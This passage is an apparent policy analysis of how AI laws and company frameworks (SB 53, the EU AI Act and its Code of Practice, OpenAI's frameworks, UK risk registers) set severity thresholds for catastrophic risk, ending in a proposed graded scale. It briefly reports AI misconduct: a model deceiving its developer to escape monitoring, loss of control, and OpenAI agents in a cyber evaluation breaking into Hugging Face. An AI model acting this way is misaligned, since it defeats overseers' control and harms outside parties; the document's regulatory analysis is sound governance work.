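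The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that a fall in the value of equity doesn't count as damage to property. If attackers break into a company worth $40 billion and its shares fall by 5%, the shareholders' $2 billion paper loss doesn't count toward the threshold. This exclusion is sensible because share prices often recover, and part of the fall reflects repair costs and stolen assets that an assessor would count anyway.

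The word "property" is the larger restriction. The California Legislature defines it as tangible or intangible, so an attack that destroys valuable data may well qualify, but lost sales probably don't. The port in the previous section had $20 million of ruined equipment and up to $1.2 billion in lost business, and it would fall far below SB 53's threshold. OpenAI's phrase "economic damage" would include the lost business, but OpenAI's threshold is too high for the port to qualify.

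SB 53 also contains some much lower thresholds. Developers have to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, and only one of the four kinds depends on the 50-person line. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or loss of control over a model counts if anybody suffers bodily injury as a result. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without any injury, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The version of SB 315 in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same four kinds but a 72-hour deadline.

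### Reasons for the numbers

OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks receive attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures cover many lesser harms. This is a decent reason to have a high tier, but it doesn't explain why the tier should start at thousands of deaths instead of at 300 or 30,000.

California's legislators gave even less explanation for their figures. SB 53 opens with sixteen findings, covering innovation, transparency, whistleblowers and the danger of AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, but none mentions 50 people or $1 billion. The Department of Technology must advise each year on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers, but it isn't required to review the definition of "catastrophic risk", which contains those figures.

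Other legislators then adopted the same numbers. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the threshold in the draft bill by saying that it came directly from California law (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He also conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". Copying makes practical sense, since a developer that operates in every state would rather apply one definition than four. But agreement among California, New York, Illinois and Anthropic is weak evidence that 50 is the right number, because the other three took it from California.

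The Centre for the Governance of AI, which published a rubric for grading company safety frameworks, admits that the rubric's own threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who works on AI, criticised the lack of justification for these figures in 2024. Mowshowitz describes the statutory numbers as a compromise between people worried about AI, who wanted them lower, and the industry, which wanted them higher.

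Any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary, but that matters little if moving it wouldn't change the assessor's work. Lowering it from 100 people to 50 would add a few scenarios but probably not change the tests, because attackers would need much the same skills and materials either way. Raising it from 50 people to several thousand could remove whole pathways from the assessment. The choice between 50 and several thousand therefore needs a justification, and neither OpenAI nor the California legislature has given much of one.

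### The case for a low line and for a high one

How high to set the severity threshold depends on what happens when a scenario crosses it. SB 53 mostly requires large developers to explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, to publish summaries and to report incidents. The Assembly committee calls this "a very light-touch approach". Under such a law, there is reason to set the threshold low, because examining an unnecessary scenario wastes some staff time, whereas skipping a relevant one may leave a dangerous capability unnoticed until somebody uses it.

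Another argument for a low line is that nobody can predict a death toll precisely. Suppose an assessor's best guess for an attack is 300 deaths, and she thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the true figure would be between 100 and 900. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about one such attack in seven would kill more than 1,000 people. She would keep the scenario if the line were 50, but a line of 1,000 would lead her to drop it because her best guess is lower, despite the one-in-seven chance of the outcome the line was meant to catch.

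Companies and governments can also learn from the incidents that cross a low line. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by the leading AI companies has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths, so the catastrophic-risk line has no track record. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the month before. thezvi argues that any reasonable person would want a law to require a report of such an event, and that the 50-person and $1 billion figures wouldn't trigger one. The example is strong, but it mainly supports adding separate reporting rules. Cimino says the federal draft already requires a report when a model breaks containment and reaches outside systems.

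The case for a high line is strongest when crossing it has drastic consequences. A company that halts development, or a government that takes a model away from millions of users, causes large and certain losses to prevent an uncertain harm. Cimino argues that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thinks the draft is weaker than a rival House bill, but he grants that a legislator who distrusted the executive branch might reasonably limit that power. His remarks appear in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

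A high severity threshold also keeps attention on the worst cases. Specialists in biological weapons are scarce, and a team with twenty scenarios will study each less carefully than a team with four. A very low threshold, combined with a vague test such as "materially contribute", could cover harms that criminals already cause with search engines and ordinary software.

Critics of the federal draft mostly object to the number together with the draft's other requirements. Mother Jones calls the threshold very high because the government would have no power over a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. The advocate Nathan Calvin, quoted by thezvi, calls it "an absurdly high bar", but he objects mostly to the requirements beyond the 50 deaths. The risk must be imminent, the agency must show in detail that no alternative would work, and the judge must weigh the harm to the developer.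 His objection to these requirements is more convincing than the objection to the number, because fifty casualties is far below the threshold OpenAI uses for its own release decisions. If the draft makes it nearly impossible to block a model, the imminence requirement and the burden of proof contribute more to that than the number does.

It would make sense, then, to set a low severity threshold for testing and reporting and a higher one for stopping a model, without requiring that harm be imminent when an attack takes years to prepare. The state laws already leave room for this. California allows developers to use "multiple-tiered thresholds" when they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

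### Harms between 50 and several thousand people

The following scenarios are invented. In each, the AI system contributed materially and gave help that wasn't already public. "In" for the federal draft applies only if the risk was imminent.

| Scenario | Harm | SB 53 | Federal draft, as reported | OpenAI's "severe harm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small chemical attack | 12 deaths, 45 serious injuries | In | Out | Out |
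| Biological attack that health services contain | 300 deaths | In | In | Out |
| Cyberattack on hospitals, directed by people | 80 deaths | Out | In | Out |
| The same attack, by an AI system acting alone | 80 deaths | In | In | Out |
| Data-wiping attack, by an AI system acting alone | $2 billion in destroyed property | In | In | Out |
| Large chemical attack | 3,000 deaths | In | Out | In |
| Pandemic from a biological attack | 200,000 deaths | In | In | In |
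| 40,000 separate frauds, run by people | $3 billion in total | Out | Out | Out |

The three definitions agree on the pandemic and the frauds but disagree on every case in between. Much of the disagreement comes from factors other than the size of the harm. The two hospital attacks kill the same number of people, but SB 53 treats them differently because of who was supervising. The large chemical attack is ten times as deadly as the contained biological one, but only the biological one is in scope under the draft.

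A high severity threshold affects coverage of chemical attacks the most. OpenAI says that biological threats have higher potential severity, so it prioritizes biological tests and uses their results as indicators for chemistry too. That is a reasonable use of limited time when the concern is harm to thousands of people, but for an attack that kills 60, it assumes that a model's ability in biology tracks its ability in chemistry, which may not be true.

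SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing risks of more than 50 casualties, even if the company's own policy sets a higher threshold for "severe" harm. But the law doesn't prescribe a standard for assessing those risks, so a developer could comply with a few paragraphs about chemical attacks and hospitals while doing nearly all its testing for pandemics. To find out whether it has, a reader has to check which scenarios the tests cover as well as the stated threshold.

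## Systemic risk in the EU AI Act as a measure of severity

The EU AI Act reserves its strictest duties on general-purpose AI for models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable of these models. Providers, the companies that put such models on the EU market, must look for these risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The definition of systemic risk contains no number of deaths or sum in euros, so an assessor can't check a scenario against it as she could against California's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion.

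### What the definition measures

The Act's definitions are on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Point 2 defines risk in the usual way, by probability and severity. Systemic risk, in point 65, has four parts:

- The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has "a significant impact on the Union market".
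- This impact results from the models' reach, or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the provider through the companies that build products on the model.

The capabilities part of the Act's definition of systemic risk compares models with one another and doesn't measure harm. Suppose a model released in 2026 could help a small group carry out a poisoning. If every leading model is far better by 2028, the older model may no longer have high-impact capabilities, even though it would help the poisoners as much as before. An assessor with a fixed threshold of 50 deaths would keep the older model in scope if the poisoning could kill that many people.

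"Significant" is the only word in the definition that describes the amount of harm, and it applies to the effect on the market. A literal reading could exclude an attack that killed many people but barely disturbed trade. Few regulators would defend that reading, since the definition also mentions public health and safety, but they would have to decide for themselves how many deaths make an impact significant. "Reasonably foreseeable" excludes far-fetched scenarios without setting a minimum probability.

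Reach and spread matter much more in the Act's definition of systemic risk than in the US laws, but the definition has no figures for them either. Elsewhere in Article 3, one form of "widespread infringement" (point 61) requires the same operator to be harming people's collective interests in at least three member states at the same time. The definition of systemic risk could have used a similar count.

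### Why the Act counts computing power

The one prominent number in these rules is a threshold for training computation. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* calls this computation one of the "relevant approximations for model capabilities". The total includes computation used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data.

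Training computation is convenient because a provider can estimate it before anybody has tested the finished model, but it is a weak indicator of harm. Two companies might each use 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model. One offers its model only to vetted customers and monitors what they do, while the other lets anyone download its model. The presumption applies equally to both models, although criminals would find the second far easier to misuse.

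The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. It considers the model's size, test results, autonomy and types of input, among other things, and presumes that the model's reach gives it a high impact once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access. This is a count of customers, so a popular but harmless model could easily reach it. A provider whose model is above the threshold can contest the presumption that it poses systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission's 2025 guidelines require the provider to base its argument on the model's capabilities.

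The computing threshold therefore determines which providers must assess systemic risk, but not which harms they should worry about. It also becomes outdated quickly, and the European Commission says it may update the threshold to keep singling out the most advanced models. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* page describes the figure as "currently under review". Raising it would release older models from the presumption even if they were no safer than before.

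### What providers decide under the Code of Practice

Providers can find more detail in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts drafted for the Commission and completed in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will assume that a company following the code complies with the Act. However, the code states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

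A provider that signs the code first lists risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. It examines the characteristics of each and decides which are systemic. Whatever it decides, it must also include four "specified" risks, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the code's safety rules:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
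- loss of human control over a model
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Only the code's entries on cyberattacks and manipulation mention scale. A provider following the text closely would have to consider a chemical attack that kills five people, but could leave out a cyberattack on one small firm. The code refers doubtful cases to the Act's definitions of risk and systemic risk, so the provider might argue that five deaths are too few to be systemic, but those definitions wouldn't settle the question.

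The code lists three essential characteristics of a systemic risk, which restate the Act: high-impact capabilities, a significant market impact and the potential to spread. It also lists six contributing characteristics. The risk may grow with the model's capabilities or with its reach, develop faster than people can respond, set off other risks, be hard or impossible to reverse, or let a few people cause disproportionate damage. The code doesn't specify how many of the six a risk needs or how to weigh them. None of them is the number of victims, so a fast-spreading nuisance could match more of them than a slow poisoning that kills hundreds. The characteristic about reversibility also groups permanent damage with damage that people could repair with extraordinary effort.

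Samwald and colleagues require signatories to estimate both the probability and the severity of each systemic risk. The estimate can be a word such as "critical", a probability distribution, or a grid of probability in percent against damage in euros. Their example grid contains the placeholder "X-Y EUR damage" instead of actual figures.

The provider must then define measurable risk tiers in terms of what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It also writes and justifies the acceptance criteria, adds a safety margin for errors in testing, and goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the unredacted framework and can challenge the reasoning, but it has no official severity threshold to compare the framework with.

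The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggests that tiers could instead reflect the expected harm from a system, and argues that stating what level is unacceptable forces people to decide how much risk they will take. People can avoid that decision when they define tiers by capability. "Helps a novice complete most of the steps" is testable, but someone still has to judge whether those steps lead to a few deaths or thousands.

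### Serious incidents and their deadlines

The rules on incidents that have already happened come closest to a graded scale of severity. Article 3 defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to at least one death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code adds deadlines that start on the day the provider learns that its model was involved.

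| What the model led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The same deadline starts to run when the provider reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The provider then updates its report at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

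This table makes more sense as a ranking of urgency than of severity, because authorities may still be able to limit the damage from a failing network or a stolen model. One death and 5,000 deaths have the same deadline, and a failed water system has an earlier one than either. The amount of harm affects reporting mainly through the word "serious", which the Act doesn't define, and through a rule that graver incidents need more detailed reports. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves unanswered.

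The word "irreversible" could also exclude long disruptions from the two-day reporting deadline. If attackers cut off a region's electricity for two weeks and engineers then restore it, the provider could argue that the disruption was reversible and that the deadline never applied. The provider would probably still have to report a cybersecurity breach, or any deaths that followed.

### Where the severity scales failed in tests

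Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested whether rules like these catch the incidents they should. They built a sequence of eight criteria from AI laws and older reporting systems in health, finance and other fields. They then applied it to ten real or alleged incidents, changing details such as the number of countries affected to see when the result changed. Under the criteria, five incidents warranted international escalation, two warranted an alert, and three warranted neither.

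The sequence worked well for sudden, severe events where AI's role was clear, such as a state-sponsored spying campaign. It worked less well for harm spread over many people. In one case, users of the chatbot Grok made up to about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. In another, OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Both cases scored 3 out of 5 in several categories of harm, but neither reached 4, the level for escalation, in any category. The scale had no good description of distress, dependence or loss of dignity, and no rule for adding up moderate harms of different kinds.

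Gomez and colleagues nevertheless record both cases as passing the severity criterion, after grouping the separate interactions into one incident. This is hard to reconcile with the scores. The assessors seem to have used their own judgement to pass cases that would have failed on the written scale, which rather supports their complaint about the scale.

They criticize both the EU Act and SB 53 for having no rule for adding together related incidents. The Code of Practice lets a provider put several similar incidents in one report, but this reduces paperwork without making the incidents count as more severe. They also object that the Act mostly requires reports only after harm is confirmed, and a developer may never see that harm. The code partly addresses this objection by requiring providers to report stolen model weights even if nobody has used them yet.

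The EU AI Act's phrase "serious harm to a person's health" is too vague for a developer to test, while SB 53's figures are precise but exclude a breach that affects 10,000 people and causes real distress. Gomez and colleagues point to the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks and other financial firms, as a middle course. Its thresholds for a computer incident include effects on more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in at least two member states, and costs over €100,000. Firms must also combine incidents that share a root cause.

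Ten incidents are a small sample, and the same people designed the criteria and did the scoring. Two cases concerned armed violence, the Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets and a school shooting. Both were excluded before severity was scored, the first because existing rules exclude military uses and the second because AI wasn't among the causes. The only chemical or biological case, an alleged poison plot in India, was excluded because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. The results are therefore useful evidence about slow and scattered harm, but weak evidence about how a severity scale would handle a large attack.

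### How OpenAI supplied a number

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, had to satisfy both European and Californian rules. It uses "systemic risk" for both the EU's systemic risks and California's catastrophic risks, and defines it as a foreseeable and material risk of "severe harm". This includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. OpenAI's working definition of the EU term therefore relies on a figure from California law that the state's legislators never explained.

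OpenAI's definition uses the word "includes", so it doesn't rule out smaller harms. But its only quantity is the Californian figure, which OpenAI narrowed to "fatalities", leaving out serious injuries. The small chemical attack in the previous section, with 12 deaths and 45 serious injuries, would fall short of OpenAI's version.

OpenAI now has two definitions of severe harm in force, and both affect releases. Its Preparedness Framework still starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, while its newer framework uses a lower figure. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may differ. Under the newer framework, the company won't deploy a covered model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, so the lower figure affects deployment as well as reporting. It is hard to tell how much the lower figure changes in practice, because the risk tiers contain no casualty figures and instead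 describe abilities, such as giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

OpenAI has published no tiers for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory and prefers to monitor models after release. That may be sensible, but the code lets a provider replace tiers with other criteria only for risks outside the four it specifies, and manipulation is one of the four. The full framework that goes to the AI Office may contain more than the public summary.

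### Two events under the different tests

In two hypothetical events, a leading model gives the attackers decisive help. In the first, a small group releases a toxic chemical in a town and kills 60 people. The emergency ends in a day, and trade in the rest of the EU continues. In the second, criminals repeatedly break into payment and appointment systems in 14 member states over eight months. Services slow down and recover each time. Nobody dies, no equipment breaks, and the lost work costs €3 billion in total.

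| Test | 60 deaths in one town | Slow disruption in 14 member states |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3(65), read alone | Arguable | Very likely systemic |
| The code's specified risks | In, as a chemical attack | In, as large-scale cyberattacks |
| Deadline for a serious incident | 10 days | Probably 5 days |
| More than 50 deaths in a single incident | In | Out |
| More than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident | Out | Out |

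The attack on the town is the difficult case under Article 3(65), because the answer depends on whether one considers the event alone or the type of risk. The release itself can't spread beyond the town. But the Act defines a type of risk, and other groups could get the same help from the same model, or from any product built on it, and attack other towns. On that reading, the risk can spread across the value chain. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, providers must assess systemic risks "at Union level", which fits the wider reading better but doesn't prove it.

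The slow disruption easily fits the Act's definition because it has reach, repetition and an obvious effect on the market. It falls far short of the casualty threshold and probably doesn't meet the money threshold either, since lost work isn't damage to property and each break-in is a separate incident. DORA's threshold of two member states would clearly cover it, but no threshold based on member states would cover the attack on the town.

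A provider that follows the code should have scenarios for both the chemical attack and the disruption. If a provider defined systemic risk only as 50 deaths or $1 billion, it would prepare for the attack but could leave out the disruption.

### Whether the definition should stay open

The best argument for leaving a numerical threshold out of the definition is that some of the harms in Article 3(65) have no natural unit. Nobody has a good way to state how many manipulated voters equal one death. Gomez and colleagues warn that thresholds favour harms that are easy to count, such as casualties and property damage, over diffuse ones. An open definition also lets the Commission respond to unforeseen kinds of attack without waiting for legislators to amend the Act. It also stops a provider from dismissing a scenario because the best estimate, say 45 deaths, falls below a threshold.

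However, an open definition leaves the most important choice to the companies being supervised. Two providers could test equally capable models, choose severity thresholds that differ by a factor of a hundred, and both describe their risks as acceptable. The vagueness also hurts companies, because a cautious one can't tell when it has done enough. OpenAI's framework suggests that companies will use numbers even if the law doesn't set them. OpenAI took a number from California, where legislators had a different definition in mind.

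The case against an open definition of systemic risk seems stronger for chemical, biological and cyber risks, where deaths, costs and days of disruption can be counted. The definition could stay open if the AI Office required every provider to state, for each of these risks, the smallest harm its scenarios cover. Guidance could add several thresholds side by side, as DORA does, including one for the number of member states affected. Assessing the severity of manipulation and harm to fundamental rights would still require judgement.

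The Act's duties have applied to these models since August 2025, and companies had until 2 August 2026 to comply, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). On 27 July 2026, after amendments, Article 51 still set the presumption at 10²⁵ operations. It is too early to know how strictly the Commission will enforce the rules, or whether it will accept a figure like OpenAI's as a reading of Article 3(65).

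Much may depend on the size of the Commission's AI safety unit. The law sets no severity threshold, so the unit's staff will have to judge each provider's reasoning one scenario at a time. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that the duties would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years, and they wanted the unit to grow to 100 people.

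## Using national risk registers as a graded scale

Governments that plan for emergencies already have an official scale for grading very different harms, which the AI Office lacks. A national risk register lists the most serious emergencies a country might face, with scores for their likelihood and impact. The UK Government published its latest edition, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July. It covers 87 single risks and 8 linked scenarios, ranging from heavy snow to a pandemic, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

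### Seven dimensions and five levels

Officials score impact on seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour (such as public outrage), security, the environment and international order. Most dimensions have several indicators. Human welfare, for instance, includes evacuation and shelter as well as deaths and casualties, according to an older methodology paper in the evidence of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). Officials score the "reasonable worst case", the most severe version of an event that they consider plausible. The scores run from 0 to 5 and reflect the scope, scale and duration of the harm.

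The five levels run from minor to catastrophic. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives example bands for three of the indicators:

| Level | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2, limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3, moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4, significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
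| 5, catastrophic | More than 1,000 | More than 2,000 | Tens of billions |

Casualties here include illness, injury and effects on mental health. The small overlaps between the casualty bands are in the original and look like mistakes. The 2026 edition probably kept the same bands, since the upper limits for "moderate" in Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* match the table.

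The upper limits for deaths grow by a factor of five per level (8, 40, 200, 1,000), but those for money grow by a factor of ten, so the implied value of a death doubles with each level. It is £2.5 million at the top of level 2 (40 deaths and £100 million), £5 million at the top of level 3 and £10 million at the top of level 4. This hardly matters for floods and rail crashes, but if someone extended both columns to cover very large attacks, the implied value would reach £160 million per death at 625,000 deaths.

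The likelihood bands also grow by a factor of five, with boundaries at 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%, so an event one level higher in likelihood and one level lower in deaths has about the same expected number of deaths. To estimate the likelihood of deliberate attacks, officials weigh the attackers' intent and capability against the vulnerability of their targets. They look two years ahead instead of the usual five because malicious threats change faster. Uplift from an AI system would affect this estimate mainly through the attackers' capability. It would change the impact score only if it let them attack larger targets or do more damage to the same ones.

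In the 2025 edition, the UK Government also splits attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons by size, with smaller attacks at level 2, medium ones at level 3 and larger ones at level 5. AI developers could do the same, since many of their policies treat help with these weapons as a single danger.

A high score doesn't always mean many deaths, because the overall score combines all seven dimensions. In 2026, the UK Government raised the failure of water infrastructure to level 5 after further analysis showed much greater effects on essential services. Infosecurity Magazine reports that new scenarios for cyberattacks on data centres and water companies are "moderate" (level 3), which it explains as up to 200 deaths. But a cyberattack could reach that level through disruption and cost while killing few people.

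### How the dimensions combine

The rule for combining dimensions can change a ranking as much as the bands do. An older edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*, used five dimensions and took the mean of their scores. An attack that killed 1,500 people but did little other damage, scoring 5 for deaths, 2 for injuries and 1 for each of the other three dimensions, would have a mean of 2. A storm that scored 2 on every dimension would have the same mean, although it might kill only ten people.

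According to the UK Government, the impact score is now "driven by the most severe consequences" across the seven dimensions. The guide doesn't give a formula, but the wording suggests that a very high score on one dimension is no longer lowered by averaging it with the others. This is clearly better for scoring attacks, because an attacker who sets out to kill people may have no interest in damaging the economy or the environment.

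FEMA, the US disaster agency, defines a catastrophic incident as one with extraordinary levels of mass casualties, damage or disruption. The definition could cover nearly any disaster, but it has no numbers or lower levels, so two assessors could easily disagree about whether an attack that kills 300 people is catastrophic.

### Placing the AI thresholds on the UK scale

California's threshold of more than 50 people is near the bottom of level 3 if they all die. OpenAI's "thousands" of deaths is in level 5. The whole of level 4, from 201 to 1,000 deaths, lies between them. The distance can also be calculated:

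levels apart = log(larger threshold ÷ smaller threshold) ÷ log(growth per level)

If OpenAI's wording means at least 1,000 people, the gap is log(20) ÷ log(5), or about 1.9 levels. If "thousands" means 3,000, the gap is about 2.5 levels. For money, each level is ten times the one before, so a hundredfold difference is exactly 2 levels. At roughly 75 pence to the dollar, $1 billion is in level 3 and $100 billion is in level 5. Both gaps are about two levels, even though the ratios differ, because the two columns grow at different rates.

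Injuries complicate the comparison. An attack that seriously injures 51 people and kills nobody meets California's threshold but reaches only level 2 on the UK's casualty scale.

The UK scale can also help check whether a single definition is consistent. Google DeepMind's scheming inability safety case didn't define severe harm, so the outside reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100–1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. On the UK scale, the losses are at level 3, the deaths at levels 3 and 4, and the casualties at level 5. The reviewers could defend this difference if most casualties had minor injuries, but then the definition should say how badly hurt a casualty must be.

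### The scale in a survey of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, applied a graded scale to AI directly. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. For the risks within their expertise, they estimated how likely harm was to reach each of five levels, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", by late 2030. The upper levels have these anchors:

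| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |

Harms without a natural unit have descriptions instead, such as global democratic collapse.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody adds further safeguards specific to AI. For the category covering weapons and cyberattacks, the average was 21% (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%). With "pragmatic" safeguards, that average fell to 12%, but all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more.

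An expert could have had in mind either AI-assisted weapons killing a million people or a wave of cyberattacks costing $100 billion, so the 21% is not the chance of the first alone. Treating the two anchors as equivalent implies a value of $100,000 per death, about 1/140 of the $14.2 million that the US Department of Transportation uses, so the money anchor is far easier to reach. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors may not be equivalent, that experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm, and that the percentages are beliefs and not calibrated frequencies. They also warn against combining the figures for different risks, because catastrophes are likely to be correlated.

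The Delphi study compares its results with forecasting tournaments, where estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. Those tournaments used a much stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths. The comparison shows how much the severity threshold affects the reported probability, but because the definitions differ, it can't show that the Delphi experts were too pessimistic.

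The scale has several faults for threat modelling. The "severe" band for physical harm runs from about a hundred deaths to a million, so a large bombing and a major epidemic can get the same rating. A loss of $50 billion doesn't belong to any band. California's threshold is "substantial" in deaths but "severe" in dollars. The category for weapons and cyberattacks combines malware, autonomous weapons and biological weapons, so nobody can tell which the experts feared most. The study is decent evidence that many specialists take very large harms seriously, but it gives an assessor little help in choosing between scenarios.

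### Building a scale for AI misuse

An assessor can adapt the UK scale by deciding which dimensions to keep, how far apart to put the levels, which past events to use as anchors and how to treat mixed scores.

Deaths, serious injuries, economic loss and person-days without an essential service are probably enough dimensions for chemical, biological and cyber scenarios. Public outrage and damage to international relations matter to a government, but they are hard to estimate for an attack that hasn't happened. Without them, the scale will miss harms such as widespread distress, which Gomez and colleagues found existing scales handle badly.

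It makes sense to keep the UK's factor of five between levels for deaths and apply it to every other column, so that the ratios between columns stay the same at every level. The scale below values a death at $10 million, a round number somewhat below the US figure, and treats ten serious injuries as equal to one death, which is close to the US weight of 0.105. The UK's bands give injuries much more weight, at roughly two casualties per death. The disruption column uses the threshold suggested earlier of five million person-days, and depends more on judgement than the others.

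| Level | Deaths | Serious injuries | Economic loss | Person-days without a service | Attack with a similar death toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | 1–80 | Up to $80 million | Up to 1 million | London Bridge, 2017 (8) |
| 2 | 9–40 | 81–400 | $80–400 million | 1–5 million | Manchester Arena, 2017 (22) |
| 3 | 41–200 | 401–2,000 | $400 million–$2 billion | 5–25 million | London transport bombings, 2005 (52) |
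| 4 | 201–1,000 | 2,001–10,000 | $2–10 billion | 25–125 million | Lockerbie, 1988 (270) |
| 5 | 1,001–5,000 | 10,001–50,000 | $10–50 billion | 125–625 million | 11 September 2001 (nearly 3,000) |
| 6 | 5,001–25,000 | 50,001–250,000 | $50–250 billion | 625 million–3.1 billion | No terrorist attack |

Narrower bands would suggest more precision than most estimates have. If an assessor thinks a death toll could be three times higher or lower than her best guess, the top of her range is nine times the bottom. That range spans about 1.4 levels on this scale, but it would span more than three if each level were only double the last.

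The anchors give readers a sense of size and don't imply anything about how an AI-assisted attack would happen. Economic losses also need anchors, and accidents can provide them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a faulty software release in 2012 that lost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes, which is a level 3 loss. The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone, which puts it at level 4 or above.

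The scale also needs to continue beyond level 5, which the UK calls "catastrophic". That level has no upper limit, so an attack that kills 1,001 people gets the same score as one that kills a million. The UK Government's pandemic scenario assumes that up to half the population falls ill, which is about 34 million people, or 17,000 times the number of casualties needed for level 5. An AI developer deciding how much to spend on safeguards needs a finer distinction, though emergency planners may not, because they would already be using everything they have. If the death bands keep growing by a factor of five, a million deaths falls in level 9.

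For mixed scores, a simple rule is to take the highest level in any column and add one if at least three columns reach it. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of a band is about 2.2 times its lower limit. Two columns at that point add up to about 4.5 times the limit, just short of the next level, and three add up to about 6.7 times, which is past it. Each loss should go in only one column, because otherwise a blackout's cost could count both as money and as days without power.

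In three scenarios from the discussion of units, a toxic release killed 60 people, an attack on manufacturers' data cost $2 billion, and a power cut took away six million person-days of electricity. The rule places all three at level 3, which seems fair because their totals in dollars differed by a factor of only about five. California's thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion are also both at level 3. OpenAI's threshold is at level 5 for deaths and level 6 for money.

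### Attacks that cross borders

AI threat models should drop the geographical limit that national scales place on harm. Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 edition, scoring focuses primarily on harm within the UK, even if the event happens abroad. The older methodology paper has a separate indicator for British nationals killed or hurt in other countries, but none for other victims there.

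Suppose that criminals use an AI system to attack hospital networks in ten countries, and 30 patients die in each. Each government would record a level 2 event under the UK's bands, but the total of 300 deaths is level 4. The developer supplied the same system in all ten countries, so it should use the total.

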